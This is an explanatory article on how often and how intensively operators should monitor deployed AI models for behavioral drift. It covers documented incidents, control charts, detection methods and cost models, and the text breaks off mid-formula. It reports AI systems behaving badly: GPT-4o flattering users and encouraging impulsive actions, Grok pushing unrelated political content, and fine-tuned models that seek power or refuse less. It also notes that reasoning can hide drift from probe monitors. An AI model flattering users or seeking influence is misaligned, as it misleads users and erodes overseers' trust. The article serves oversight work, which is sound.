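# How often and how hard to monitor deployed AI models for behavioral drift

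## What drifts in a deployed model and what a monitoring scheme decides

Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI system behaves, compared with a reference period. The behavior measured during that period is the baseline. A single bad answer doesn't establish drift, because language models choose their words partly at random and the answer may be chance. Drift shows up as a shift in how often an unwanted behavior occurs, so an operator can detect it only by measuring that frequency repeatedly. In factory quality control, where engineers have worked on the same problem for a century, a system is called "in control" before drift begins and "out of control" afterwards. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in 5% of cases every week is still in control, because the term means only that its behavior is stable.

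### Where drift comes from

Many known causes of drift are changes made by the company that runs the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, separate changes to the model from changes to the software and hardware that serve it. On the model side, a provider may train the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) further, or store them at lower precision to save money (quantization). It may also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. On the serving side, new software or different chips can change the outputs even when the weights stay the same. Customers rarely hear about these changes. The same researchers followed 189 commercial endpoints and found 37 suspected changes that no provider explained.

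Drift can also occur without any action by the provider. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points to new groups of users, changes in the documents a system retrieves or the tools it calls, and loops in which users' feedback shapes later outputs. An agent with memory, meaning a system that carries notes from one task to the next, can drift through ordinary use because its stored notes affect its later behavior. Xie notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn in this way.

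A change in the inputs can look exactly like a change in the model. Suppose an assistant answers 5% of medical questions badly and 0.5% of all others, and medical questions make up a tenth of its traffic. Its overall failure rate is 0.95%. If the medical share doubles, the rate rises to 1.4% even though the model hasn't changed. Both kinds of change count as drift of the system because users get more bad answers either way, but the remedies differ. Restoring an earlier model won't reverse a change in the questions users ask. Operators can tell the two apart with probes, which are fixed test prompts they send to the deployed system at each check. If the score on live traffic changes and the score on the probes doesn't, the inputs are the first thing to suspect. However, probes can miss a fault in the system. One of the incidents below involved a fault that appeared only in sessions left idle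 for an hour, which no single-question probe would have detected.

### Incidents that developers have documented

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 is a case of drift through retraining. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Users' stored memories also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system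 prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The company had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so the company had no measurements that contradicted the good results.

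Faults in serving software can last much longer. During August and early September 2025, three separate bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of them from August 5 to September 4. It affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and a larger share from August 29. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. The other two bugs were a server misconfiguration and a compiler fault. Because each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs. It also admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according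 to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026, this time in the software wrapped around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, accepting slightly weaker results for faster ones. It reversed the decision on April 7, after users objected.
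- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, and the tool became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

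Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's interface saw none of this. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but found them hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the faults.

The incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok were abrupt and short. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt without authorization, and Grok began to bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI conceded that the change had bypassed its code review and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team. Users had spotted the fault, and it was over within hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. On July 7, an update to surrounding code fed outdated instructions into the prompt. The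 update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Chauvin and colleagues count three such prompt incidents in 2025, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees.

Users' complaints helped expose nearly all of these faults. This is partly because drift that nobody notices gets no postmortem, so these cases are weak evidence of how common drift is. They do show that complaints work poorly as an alarm, since in two of the cases a month passed before the developer undid the change.

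### From complaints to a control chart

Xie argues that the operator of a language model should continuously ask whether the system's behavior has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good. In Xie's proposal, each completed interaction gets a score, Z, for some property such as reliability or safety. A detection statistic, W, summarizes the scores so far, and an alarm goes off the first time W exceeds a threshold, b. The operator sets b to keep false alarms rare under the baseline, then tries to detect changes as quickly as that limit allows. After an alarm, the operator may need to rebuild any accuracy guarantee calibrated on the old behavior.

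The argument, written as an invited discussion for the journal *The American Statistician*, sets out a program and reports no experiment. It also assumes that every interaction already has a score, so it leaves open how often to check and how much to score when an operator must pay a person or another model to do the scoring.

Manufacturers faced those questions first. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced the control chart in a memo in May 1924. An inspector takes a small sample from the production line at regular intervals, measures it, and plots the result over time. A center line marks the baseline average. Control limits, usually three standard deviations from the center, mark how far a stable process should vary by chance. A point beyond them is an alarm, and someone then looks for a cause. Shewhart chose three standard deviations because it worked in practice, and he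 did not think any statistical theorem justified it.

Applying this to an AI system requires several decisions. The first is which unwanted behavior to score, and who or what judges whether an interaction shows it. This comes before the statistics because, as the GPT-4o case shows, a chart of some other trait would have stayed flat through the whole episode. The next decisions are the sampling interval h, which is the time between checks, and the sample size n, which is the number of interactions scored at each check. The alarm rule, including its control limit, follows.

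Finally, a monitoring scheme decides what follows an alarm. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature. The speed of the remedy matters because users stay exposed until it takes effect. OpenAI needed about a day to complete its rollback after deciding on it, and in the meantime changed the system prompt, which was faster, to limit the harm.

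### Run lengths, and the price of a shorter delay

An alarm can sound when there is no drift, which is a false alarm, or it can sound late. The time from the start of drift to the alarm is called the detection delay. Engineers summarize both problems with the average run length (ARL), the mean number of checks until an alarm. ARL0 is the average run length without drift and should be long, while ARL1 is the average run length after a drift of a stated size and should be short.

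Suppose a judge flagged 5% of an assistant's answers as flattery during the baseline period, and the operator now scores 100 answers once a day. On a normal day, about five answers are flagged, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is 11.5, so 12 or more flags trigger the alarm. If the answers are independent of each other, the chance of this happening without any drift is 0.43%. ARL0 is the inverse of that chance, about 234 checks, or one false alarm in roughly eight months. If the flattery rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm at each check rises to 30%, and ARL1 is about 3.4 checks.

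Individual cases vary widely around these averages. About one such drift in six gets through five checks in a row without an alarm. The delay also depends heavily on the size of the drift. A fault that spoils 2% of requests raises the flagged share only from 5% to about 7%, and the same daily chart then takes 21 checks on average to raise an alarm. A bug that affects a small percentage of traffic, like the one that began on August 5, 2025, can therefore go undetected for weeks under a scheme that looks reasonable.

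Suppose the operator wants to catch the doubling sooner. On average a drift begins halfway between two checks, so the expected delay is (ARL1 − ½) × h, which here comes to 2.9 days. There are several ways to cut it to about half:

| Scheme | Answers scored per day | False alarms per year | Mean delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers daily, alarm at 12 flags | 100 | 1.6 | 2.9 days |
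| 100 answers daily, alarm at 10 flags | 100 | 10 | 1.3 days |
| 200 answers daily, alarm at 20 flags | 200 | 1.0 | 1.4 days |
| 100 answers every 12 hours, alarm at 12 flags | 200 | 3.1 | 1.4 days |

Lowering the limit requires no extra scoring, but it makes false alarms more than six times as frequent. A drifted system often produces nine or ten flags in a hundred, but a healthy one sometimes does too, so any limit low enough to catch more drift also raises more false alarms. Only more data reduces this overlap, because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to n, while the random scatter grows only with its square root. Alarm rules that combine successive samples make better use of the same scores, but the operator must still choose between catching more drift and raising fewer false alarms. The best row of the table depends on the relative burden of scoring an answer,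 handling a false alarm and leaving drift undetected for a day.

The arithmetic is optimistic for real traffic, because answers from one conversation, or to one insistent user, resemble each other. Xie stresses that this kind of dependence is normal for deployed models. It makes flags cluster, and false alarms come more often than the table suggests. Daily checks can also miss short faults, whatever the sample size. A fault that lasts 16 hours, as Grok's did in July 2025, has a one-in-three chance of falling entirely between two checks.

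### What the law requires

The European Union legally requires some operators to watch for such changes. Under Article 72 of its AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. High-risk systems are those intended for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. The duty does not cover a general chatbot unless its provider intends it for such a use.

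The European Union changed the Act's dates in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, outside Chapter III. The amended timetable, which the compliance firm Holistic AI reprints in *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, does not list Article 72 among the exceptions to the general starting date of August 2, 2026. On that reading, the monitoring duty already applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* takes the same view for AI in regulated products.

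As a result, providers must monitor their continuing compliance with requirements that do not bind them yet. A grace period weakens the duty further. The preamble to the European Union's amending law exempts types of system that were on the market before the relevant date from additional obligations, as long as their design stays the same. It is therefore uncertain how much monitoring a regulator could demand before December 2027.

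Article 72 does not set a sampling interval, a sample size or an acceptable delay. It requires monitoring to be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks. The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a uniform template for monitoring plans, to let providers fit the plan to their own organization. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

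## Choosing what to measure and what each observation costs

Under Article 72, providers can choose their own measurements, which vary enormously in cost. An operator can send a model a one-letter prompt and record the probabilities it computes for the next word, which costs less than two thousandths of a cent. With this method, the operator can detect within a day or so that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters to anyone. The operator can also measure the unwanted behavior itself by paying a person to read whole conversations, though few operators can afford to do this often.

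| Observation | What it detects | What it misses | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | Most changes to the weights or the serving software | Faults outside the model; whether the change does harm | $0.00002 per request |
| Text answers to fixed probes, compared as distributions | Replacement of the model and many smaller changes | The same | $0.0003 to $0.05 |
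| Judged probes | A rise in a chosen behavior under test conditions | Changes in what users ask; behavior that appears only outside tests | About $1.50 for 180 probes |
| Judged samples of live traffic | A rise in the behavior as users meet it | Rare failures; whatever the judge overlooks | For 100 answers, about $0.50 with a model as judge or $200 with people |
| Audits led by an agent or a person | Problems that nobody listed in advance | Nearly half of harmful fine-tunes, in the best automated setup of one test | From about $1 for an agent; days of staff time for people |

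The costs of judging rest on assumptions explained below. The other dollar figures come from published tests.

### Log-probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These log-probabilities carry more information than the text because a small change in the model shifts them even when the chosen token stays the same. But they also vary between identical requests, depending on which chip handles the request and what else the server is processing, so a tracker can't just check whether two readings are equal.

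Chauvin and colleagues get around the fluctuation in four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for a single token of output, and record the log-probabilities that come back (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider). Do this N times in each of two periods.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a response omits a token that other responses include, fill the gap with the lowest value in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
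3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all m tokens: S = (1/m) × Σ |average in period 1 − average in period 2|.
4. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and compute S again. Repeat many times. The share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

The last step is a permutation test. If the endpoint has not changed, the real split into "earlier" and "later" is no different from a random one, so its S should be typical of the values from random splits. A very small p-value suggests that the endpoint has changed.

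To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding noise. With ten responses per period, S was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The equivalent figure was 87.8% for a test with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 67.0% for a comparison of longer sampled texts. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap widely, so these figures alone don't establish that log-probabilities detect more. But the log-probability method still reliably detected changes when only a thousandth of the weights had been deleted, whereas the algebra test needed about a sixteenth.

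At the GPT-4.1 prices used in the study, hourly sampling costs $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $146 with sampled texts and $332 with algebra questions. DailyBench, an earlier monitoring project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Access is the main practical limit. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities, and a provider can restrict access at any time. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, requiring at least 16 output tokens.

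The method also can't detect faults outside the model. For example, a tracker that called Anthropic's models directly would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. It can also miss faults that affect only some requests. If a fault affects 2% of requests at random, a day of hourly queries has a 62% chance of missing it.

### Endpoints that return only text

Two methods from 2026 don't need log-probabilities. The first is B3IT, introduced in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable token, most prompts produce the same first token every time. On the few border inputs, rounding or server noise decides which of the two tokens appears. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie,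 and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each to establish a baseline. Each check sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answers with the baseline. When two answers are equally likely, three draws agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be unreliable and the method averages over all five.

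In tests on altered open models, the border-input method performed nearly as well as log-probability tracking. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the cheapest alternative that came close in performance. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because it needs to see the first token.

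The second method addresses a more specific suspicion, that a reseller advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model five questions, 50 times each. Each question asks it to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colors. Models have stable and distinctive preferences in such choices. They use a chi-squared test to compare the answers to each question with 1,000 stored answers from the official endpoint, then combine the five p-values into one.

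An audit of 250 requests costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time $0.06 to $0.96 for the stored answers. For the four advertised models on which the researchers varied the number of requests, this audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. That figure overstates how well the method would work as a continuous monitor, because it averages one case where the endpoint served the advertised model with fifteen substitutions. The test is set to a 5% false-alarm rate, so an operator who ran it daily on an unchanged endpoint would get a false alarm about every 20 days. A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also trigger an alarm when the model is the same. The experiments don't show how the test handles a small update to the same model, because every substitute was a different model.

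Operators can also measure features of ordinary prose. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had several models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features such as sentiment and vocabulary variety. Simple features were enough to tell the models apart. However, an operator has to pay for whole texts, while B3IT needs only single tokens.

### How often deployed models change

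Log-probability tracking is cheap enough to show how often commercial endpoints change. Chauvin and colleagues queried their 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. With no record of true changes to check against, they used a very cautious alarm rule. It compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and also stood at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. The 37 suspected changes were spread unevenly across providers:

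| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years observed | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
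| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

The overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or one about every 14 months, is a reasonable starting value for the drift rate λ, which is needed to calculate the best sampling interval. If changes arrive independently, a count of 37 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.6 and 1.2 a year. The real uncertainty is larger because one decision by a provider can alter several endpoints at once. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on a paid copy of the same endpoint.

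The figures for single providers are much less certain. OpenAI had no suspected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but that is still compatible with a rate of 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Almost all the suspected changes (34 of 37) affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. Nebius told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

The B3IT study suggests a higher rate. Its daily checks of 53 inexpensive endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes on eight of them, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. The study counted a change only if there were at least four days of stable readings both before and after it, so it would have missed any change near the start or end of the period. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.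 An operator who rents a model from a low-cost host should probably start with a λ of 2 or more per year, and one who uses a large developer's own endpoint should probably start below 1.

Both rates include changes of every kind, even harmless ones, and leave out drift that begins with new users, edited documents or an agent's memory, so neither is exactly the rate an operator needs. An operator who wants the rate at which flattery increases has to guess what share of changes affect flattery, because no published count gives that share.

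### When a change does no harm

In one case on Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had altered how it converts numbers into text. Users may not have noticed. The log-probability method also can't distinguish new software from a new model.

Measures that compare whole sets of answers have the same limitation. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) put one question to a model many times, group the answers by meaning and compute how far the distribution has moved since the baseline. Their simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the answers at baseline and its share now. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.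 They note that such a distance describes change without determining whether it is desirable. To determine that, the operator must mark some answers as undesirable and track their share.

Measuring a model's accuracy requires a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can decide the result. In one experiment, a model had to classify a borrower whose correct category was medium risk. With one version of the prompt, some answers began with "high risk" and then corrected themselves. Scoring only the first category mentioned counted these answers as failures, although every response to that prompt was correct when scored in full.

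### Judged probes and the smallest drift they can show

With judged probes, a judge, usually another model, scores each answer for the unwanted behavior. The most careful study of their precision is *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan borrows the procedure for checking a laboratory scale, which is to weigh the same object twice and then weigh known standards.

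The known standards were models deliberately made to drift. Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, called the dose, from none to all, while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The models then answered probes on other subjects. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. A larger model scored each answer as aligned or not.

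Putting every probe to the same model twice gave readings that typically differed by about 3 percentage points, purely by chance. From this scatter, Kaplan computed the smallest drift that the probes would detect 80% of the time. It was around 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models nearer the middle of the scale. Detecting drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Extra wordings of the same question help less, because answers to them tend to agree.

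One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this hid most of the drift:

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

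At a dose of 75%, a monitor that probed the model with reasoning on would have found no drift, although the same weights had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. Even a few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, the measured drift at that dose fell from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training.

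Users with reasoning on were largely protected, so a reading that showed little drift was accurate for them. The danger comes when someone shortens the reasoning, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026 to get faster answers. An operator should therefore run the probes both in the configuration that users get and with reasoning off. The evidence covers only two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and drift that the experimenter introduced deliberately, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

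The experiment also shows why a harmless change makes a good control. Training on entirely correct medical advice moved an internal reading associated with power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward, yet it did not make the model's answers to the probes more self-interested. An alarm based on that reading alone would therefore have gone off for the correct advice too. However, the correct advice seemed to weaken the models' refusal of harmful requests, by 19 points in one model and 31 in the other with reasoning off. Kaplan treats these results as exploratory, but they suggest that an update made for a harmless purpose can still have harmful effects.

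Judged probes cost far more than log-probabilities because the operator pays for a full answer and then for the judge. Miao and colleagues list a September 2026 price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for both GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Suppose the tested model answers a short question in 300 tokens, and the judge reads 1,500 tokens, including its instructions, and writes 200. The answer costs about $0.003 and the judgment $0.005, so 180 probes cost roughly $1.50. Reasoning can multiply this cost. Kaplan allowed up to 8,000 tokens per reply, which would cost up to $0.08 at the same price.

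### How a judge's errors shrink the drift

Judges make two kinds of mistakes. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of truly bad answers that the judge flags, and f the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If a fraction p of all answers is truly bad, the flagged share is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

When p rises, q rises only (s − f) times as much. Kaplan's study gives an idea of realistic values. On 200 medical questions that each had a harmful and a correct answer available, the judge flagged 77% of the harmful answers and none of the correct ones. With zero errors in 200, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

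If the judge that flags 5% of the assistant's answers as flattery catches 77% of flattery and wrongly flags 2% of other answers, because flattery is easy to confuse with politeness, the true rate of flattery is 4%, since 0.77 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.96 = 0.05. If the true rate doubles to 8%, the flagged share rises only to 0.77 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.08. The daily chart of 100 answers with an alarm at 12 flags takes 3.4 checks on average to detect a rise in the flagged share to 10%, but 9.7 to detect a rise to 8%. With a perfect judge, the alarm could be set at 11 flags, which would detect the same doubling in flattery in 5.7 checks on average and produce about half as many false alarms.

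The operator can recover the true rate by solving for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

For a flagged share of 8%, this gives (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.75 = 0.08, as it should. The correction is useful for reporting how bad the problem is, but it doesn't help the chart detect drift sooner, because dividing by 0.75 magnifies the random scatter as much as the drift. The chart can therefore use the raw flagged share.

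Kaplan found that the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in a comparison, and concluded that adding questions improves precision more than improving the judge does. This holds for random inconsistency, which Kaplan measured by having the same answers scored twice, a test that doesn't reveal consistent errors. A judge that overlooks the same 23% of bad answers every time adds no noise, but it makes the measured drift smaller and therefore harder to detect.

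Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out as long as they are the same before and after a change, so a judge can monitor a model more capable than itself. The argument fails if the judge changes. If an update to the judge raised its false-positive rate from 2% to 4%, the share of answers flagged would rise from 5% to 6.9% with no change in the assistant. The operator should therefore keep the judge's version fixed and store the sampled answers, so that a new judge can rescore them before it takes over.

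If 4% of answers contain flattery, 200 randomly chosen answers would include only about eight true cases, far too few to estimate s. Estimating s to within about 6 percentage points takes 200 true cases, which would mean reading 5,000 answers. Known examples like Kaplan's require much less reading, but they may be easier or harder to judge than real conversations. For rare behaviors, the false-positive rate f matters most. If one answer in a thousand is bad, the same judge produces about 26 false flags for every correct one.

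### Live traffic and the choice of criterion

Live traffic supplies the answers for free, so the operator pays only for the judging. At the assumed $0.005 per judgment, having a model score 100 answers a day costs $0.50 a day, or about $180 a year. A person who takes three minutes per answer at $40 an hour costs $2 per answer, or $73,000 a year for the same sample. Most operators will use a model for the routine scoring and people to check its scores.

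These answers reflect what users encounter, but they can be a biased sample because people respond to the system being monitored. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) studied this effect by simulating an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. When doctors trust the algorithm, they schedule follow-up visits for the patients it marks as high-risk. The visits keep some of those patients well, so correct warnings look like errors.

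The researchers compared three criteria for raising an alarm. The loosest required the algorithm's average accuracy to stay above a threshold. A stricter one required this within each of several patient groups. The strictest required that the predicted risk not be noticeably more extreme than the true risk for any group. They tested each criterion on ordinary data and on data in which follow-up visits were assigned partly at random. They also included a naive monitor that ignored the feedback. All the monitors used CUSUM charts, which add up deviations from the baseline over time, with the same 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

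Among the monitors that corrected for the feedback, those with the strictest criterion consistently detected the change best, and their lead tended to be larger when the deterioration was small or confined to fewer patients. The naive monitor was the fastest of all when the algorithm got worse for everyone, but among the slowest in some other cases. Randomizing the follow-up visits helped only when the deterioration affected patients who received one. When it affected other patients, randomizing slowed detection because ordinary practice already supplied more data on them.

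These are simulations of a medical predictor, and the ranking may not carry over to a chatbot, but the bias has a close counterpart there. If a filter or a human agent takes over the riskiest conversations, the remaining sample makes the assistant look safer than it is. An operator who knows the probability that each kind of conversation stays with the assistant can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds that rarely stay.

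Some evidence from language models also favors narrow criteria. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined probes of seven traits into one score. A model trained only on harmful advice showed no clear change in that score, even though the self-interest measure within it had fallen by about 18 points. A chart of overall quality can hide drift in the same way, so the operator should chart the particular behavior that would cause harm, separately for the topics where it would matter most. However, Feng and colleagues point out that the strictest criterion can raise an alarm over a small group for which the system never worked well, even if nothing has changed.

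### Audits

In an audit, unlike a fixed set of measurements, the auditor decides what to try next. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model audit whether a customer's additional training had made a model dangerous. The basic version of this auditor could read the training data and question the model as it was before and after the training. An audit took about 24 steps over several minutes and cost about $1.

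At a 1% false-positive rate, the basic auditing agent caught 20.3% of the harmful cases. A version with more tools caught 56.2% but cost more. When another agent reviewed ten basic audits before reaching a verdict, detection rose to about 50%, for at least ten times the price of a single basic audit. Much of this performance depends on access that only the provider has. An agent that could question the models but not read the training data caught 1.4%.

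Some of the apparent false positives were not clearly mistakes, because harmless training had slightly weakened the model's safeguards and the agent had detected this. With enough effort, an auditor can get almost any model to behave badly. An audit for drift therefore needs to test the earlier version with the same effort, as a comparison.

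## Choosing how often to check: the cost model

Each check costs money, but longer gaps between checks give undetected drift more time to do harm. The interval with the lowest total cost lies somewhere between constant checking and none at all. Operators of AI systems have little published guidance on finding it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, counts 19 sources that report difficulty in making such tradeoffs and nine that address it. It lists what share of production traffic to sample as an open problem.

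Quality engineers have had a method for choosing how often to check a process since 1956, when Acheson J. Duncan published *The Economic Design of X̄ Charts Used to Maintain Current Control of a Process*. Duncan wrote a formula for the average net income of a process under a control chart, and showed how to find the sample size, sampling interval and control limits that roughly maximize it. Before then, engineers had usually chosen sample sizes and control limits by statistical criteria alone. Many variants followed Duncan's model, and in 1986 Lorenzen and Vance combined them into one formula in *The Economic Design of Control Charts: A Unified Approach*.

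A design optimized with a cost model can cost much less than a conventional one. Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, applied such a model to two foundries. The conventional design sampled 30 castings every hour and used limits of three standard deviations. The optimized designs lowered the calculated cost by 14% in one foundry and 34% in the other. Both used narrower limits, but one sampled less than once an hour and the other more than twice an hour. The savings are estimates from the model, not amounts the foundries recorded.

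### The cycle

The model treats the life of a monitored system as a series of cycles, each with five stages:

1. The system runs in control for an average time of 1/λ, where λ is the drift rate.
2. A drift begins at some moment between two checks.
3. Each later check has a probability P, called the power, of raising an alarm, so ARL1 is 1/P.
4. Someone looks for the cause and finds it.
5. Someone repairs the system, which returns to its baseline, and a new cycle begins.

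Each check on a healthy system has a probability α of raising a false alarm, which can interrupt the first stage. Since every cycle starts afresh, the long-run cost per hour is the expected cost of one cycle divided by its expected length.

Most of the costs in a factory have a close counterpart for a deployed model:

| Symbol | In a factory | For a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| a | Fixed cost of taking a sample | Collecting the logs, running the scoring job and reading the result |
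| b | Cost of measuring one item | Cost of judging one reply |
| C0, C1 | Hourly cost of defective items, in and out of control | Hourly harm from bad replies, before and after drift |
| F | Cost of a false alarm | Engineers' time, plus losses from any feature they suspend |
| W | Cost of finding and repairing a real fault | Diagnosis, rollback or retraining |
| g | Time to measure one item | Time to score one reply |
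| T0 | Time spent on a false alarm | The same |
| T1, T2 | Time to find the cause, and to repair it | Time to diagnose the drift, and to roll back or patch |
| γ1, γ2 | 1 if production continues during the search (γ1) or repair (γ2), otherwise 0 | 1 if the service stays online, otherwise 0 |

The last row depends on how the operator responds. OpenAI kept GPT-4o online while it rolled back the update that made it flatter users, so γ1 and γ2 would both be 1. xAI took Grok offline in July 2025, which stops the harm but deprives users of the service. Duncan's version covered only processes that keep running during the search, and it left out the cost of repair. Lorenzen and Vance added γ1 and γ2 so that one formula could cover both responses.

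### The full formula

Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, set out the Lorenzen-Vance formula for charts that judge each sample separately. It is easiest to read in parts. Let B be the expected time that the system spends in service after drifting:

B = h/P − τ + gn + γ1T1 + γ2T2

Here τ is the average time from the last check before the drift to the drift's start. Subtracting τ from h/P gives the average wait from the start of the drift to the check that raises the alarm. The term gn is the time needed to score that check's sample.

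The expected cost of a cycle is then

C0/λ + C1B + sαF + W + [(a + bn)/h] × (1/λ + B),

where s is the average number of checks during the in-control period. The terms are, in order, the harm before the drift, the harm after it, the false alarms, the repair, and the checks themselves.

The expected length of a cycle is

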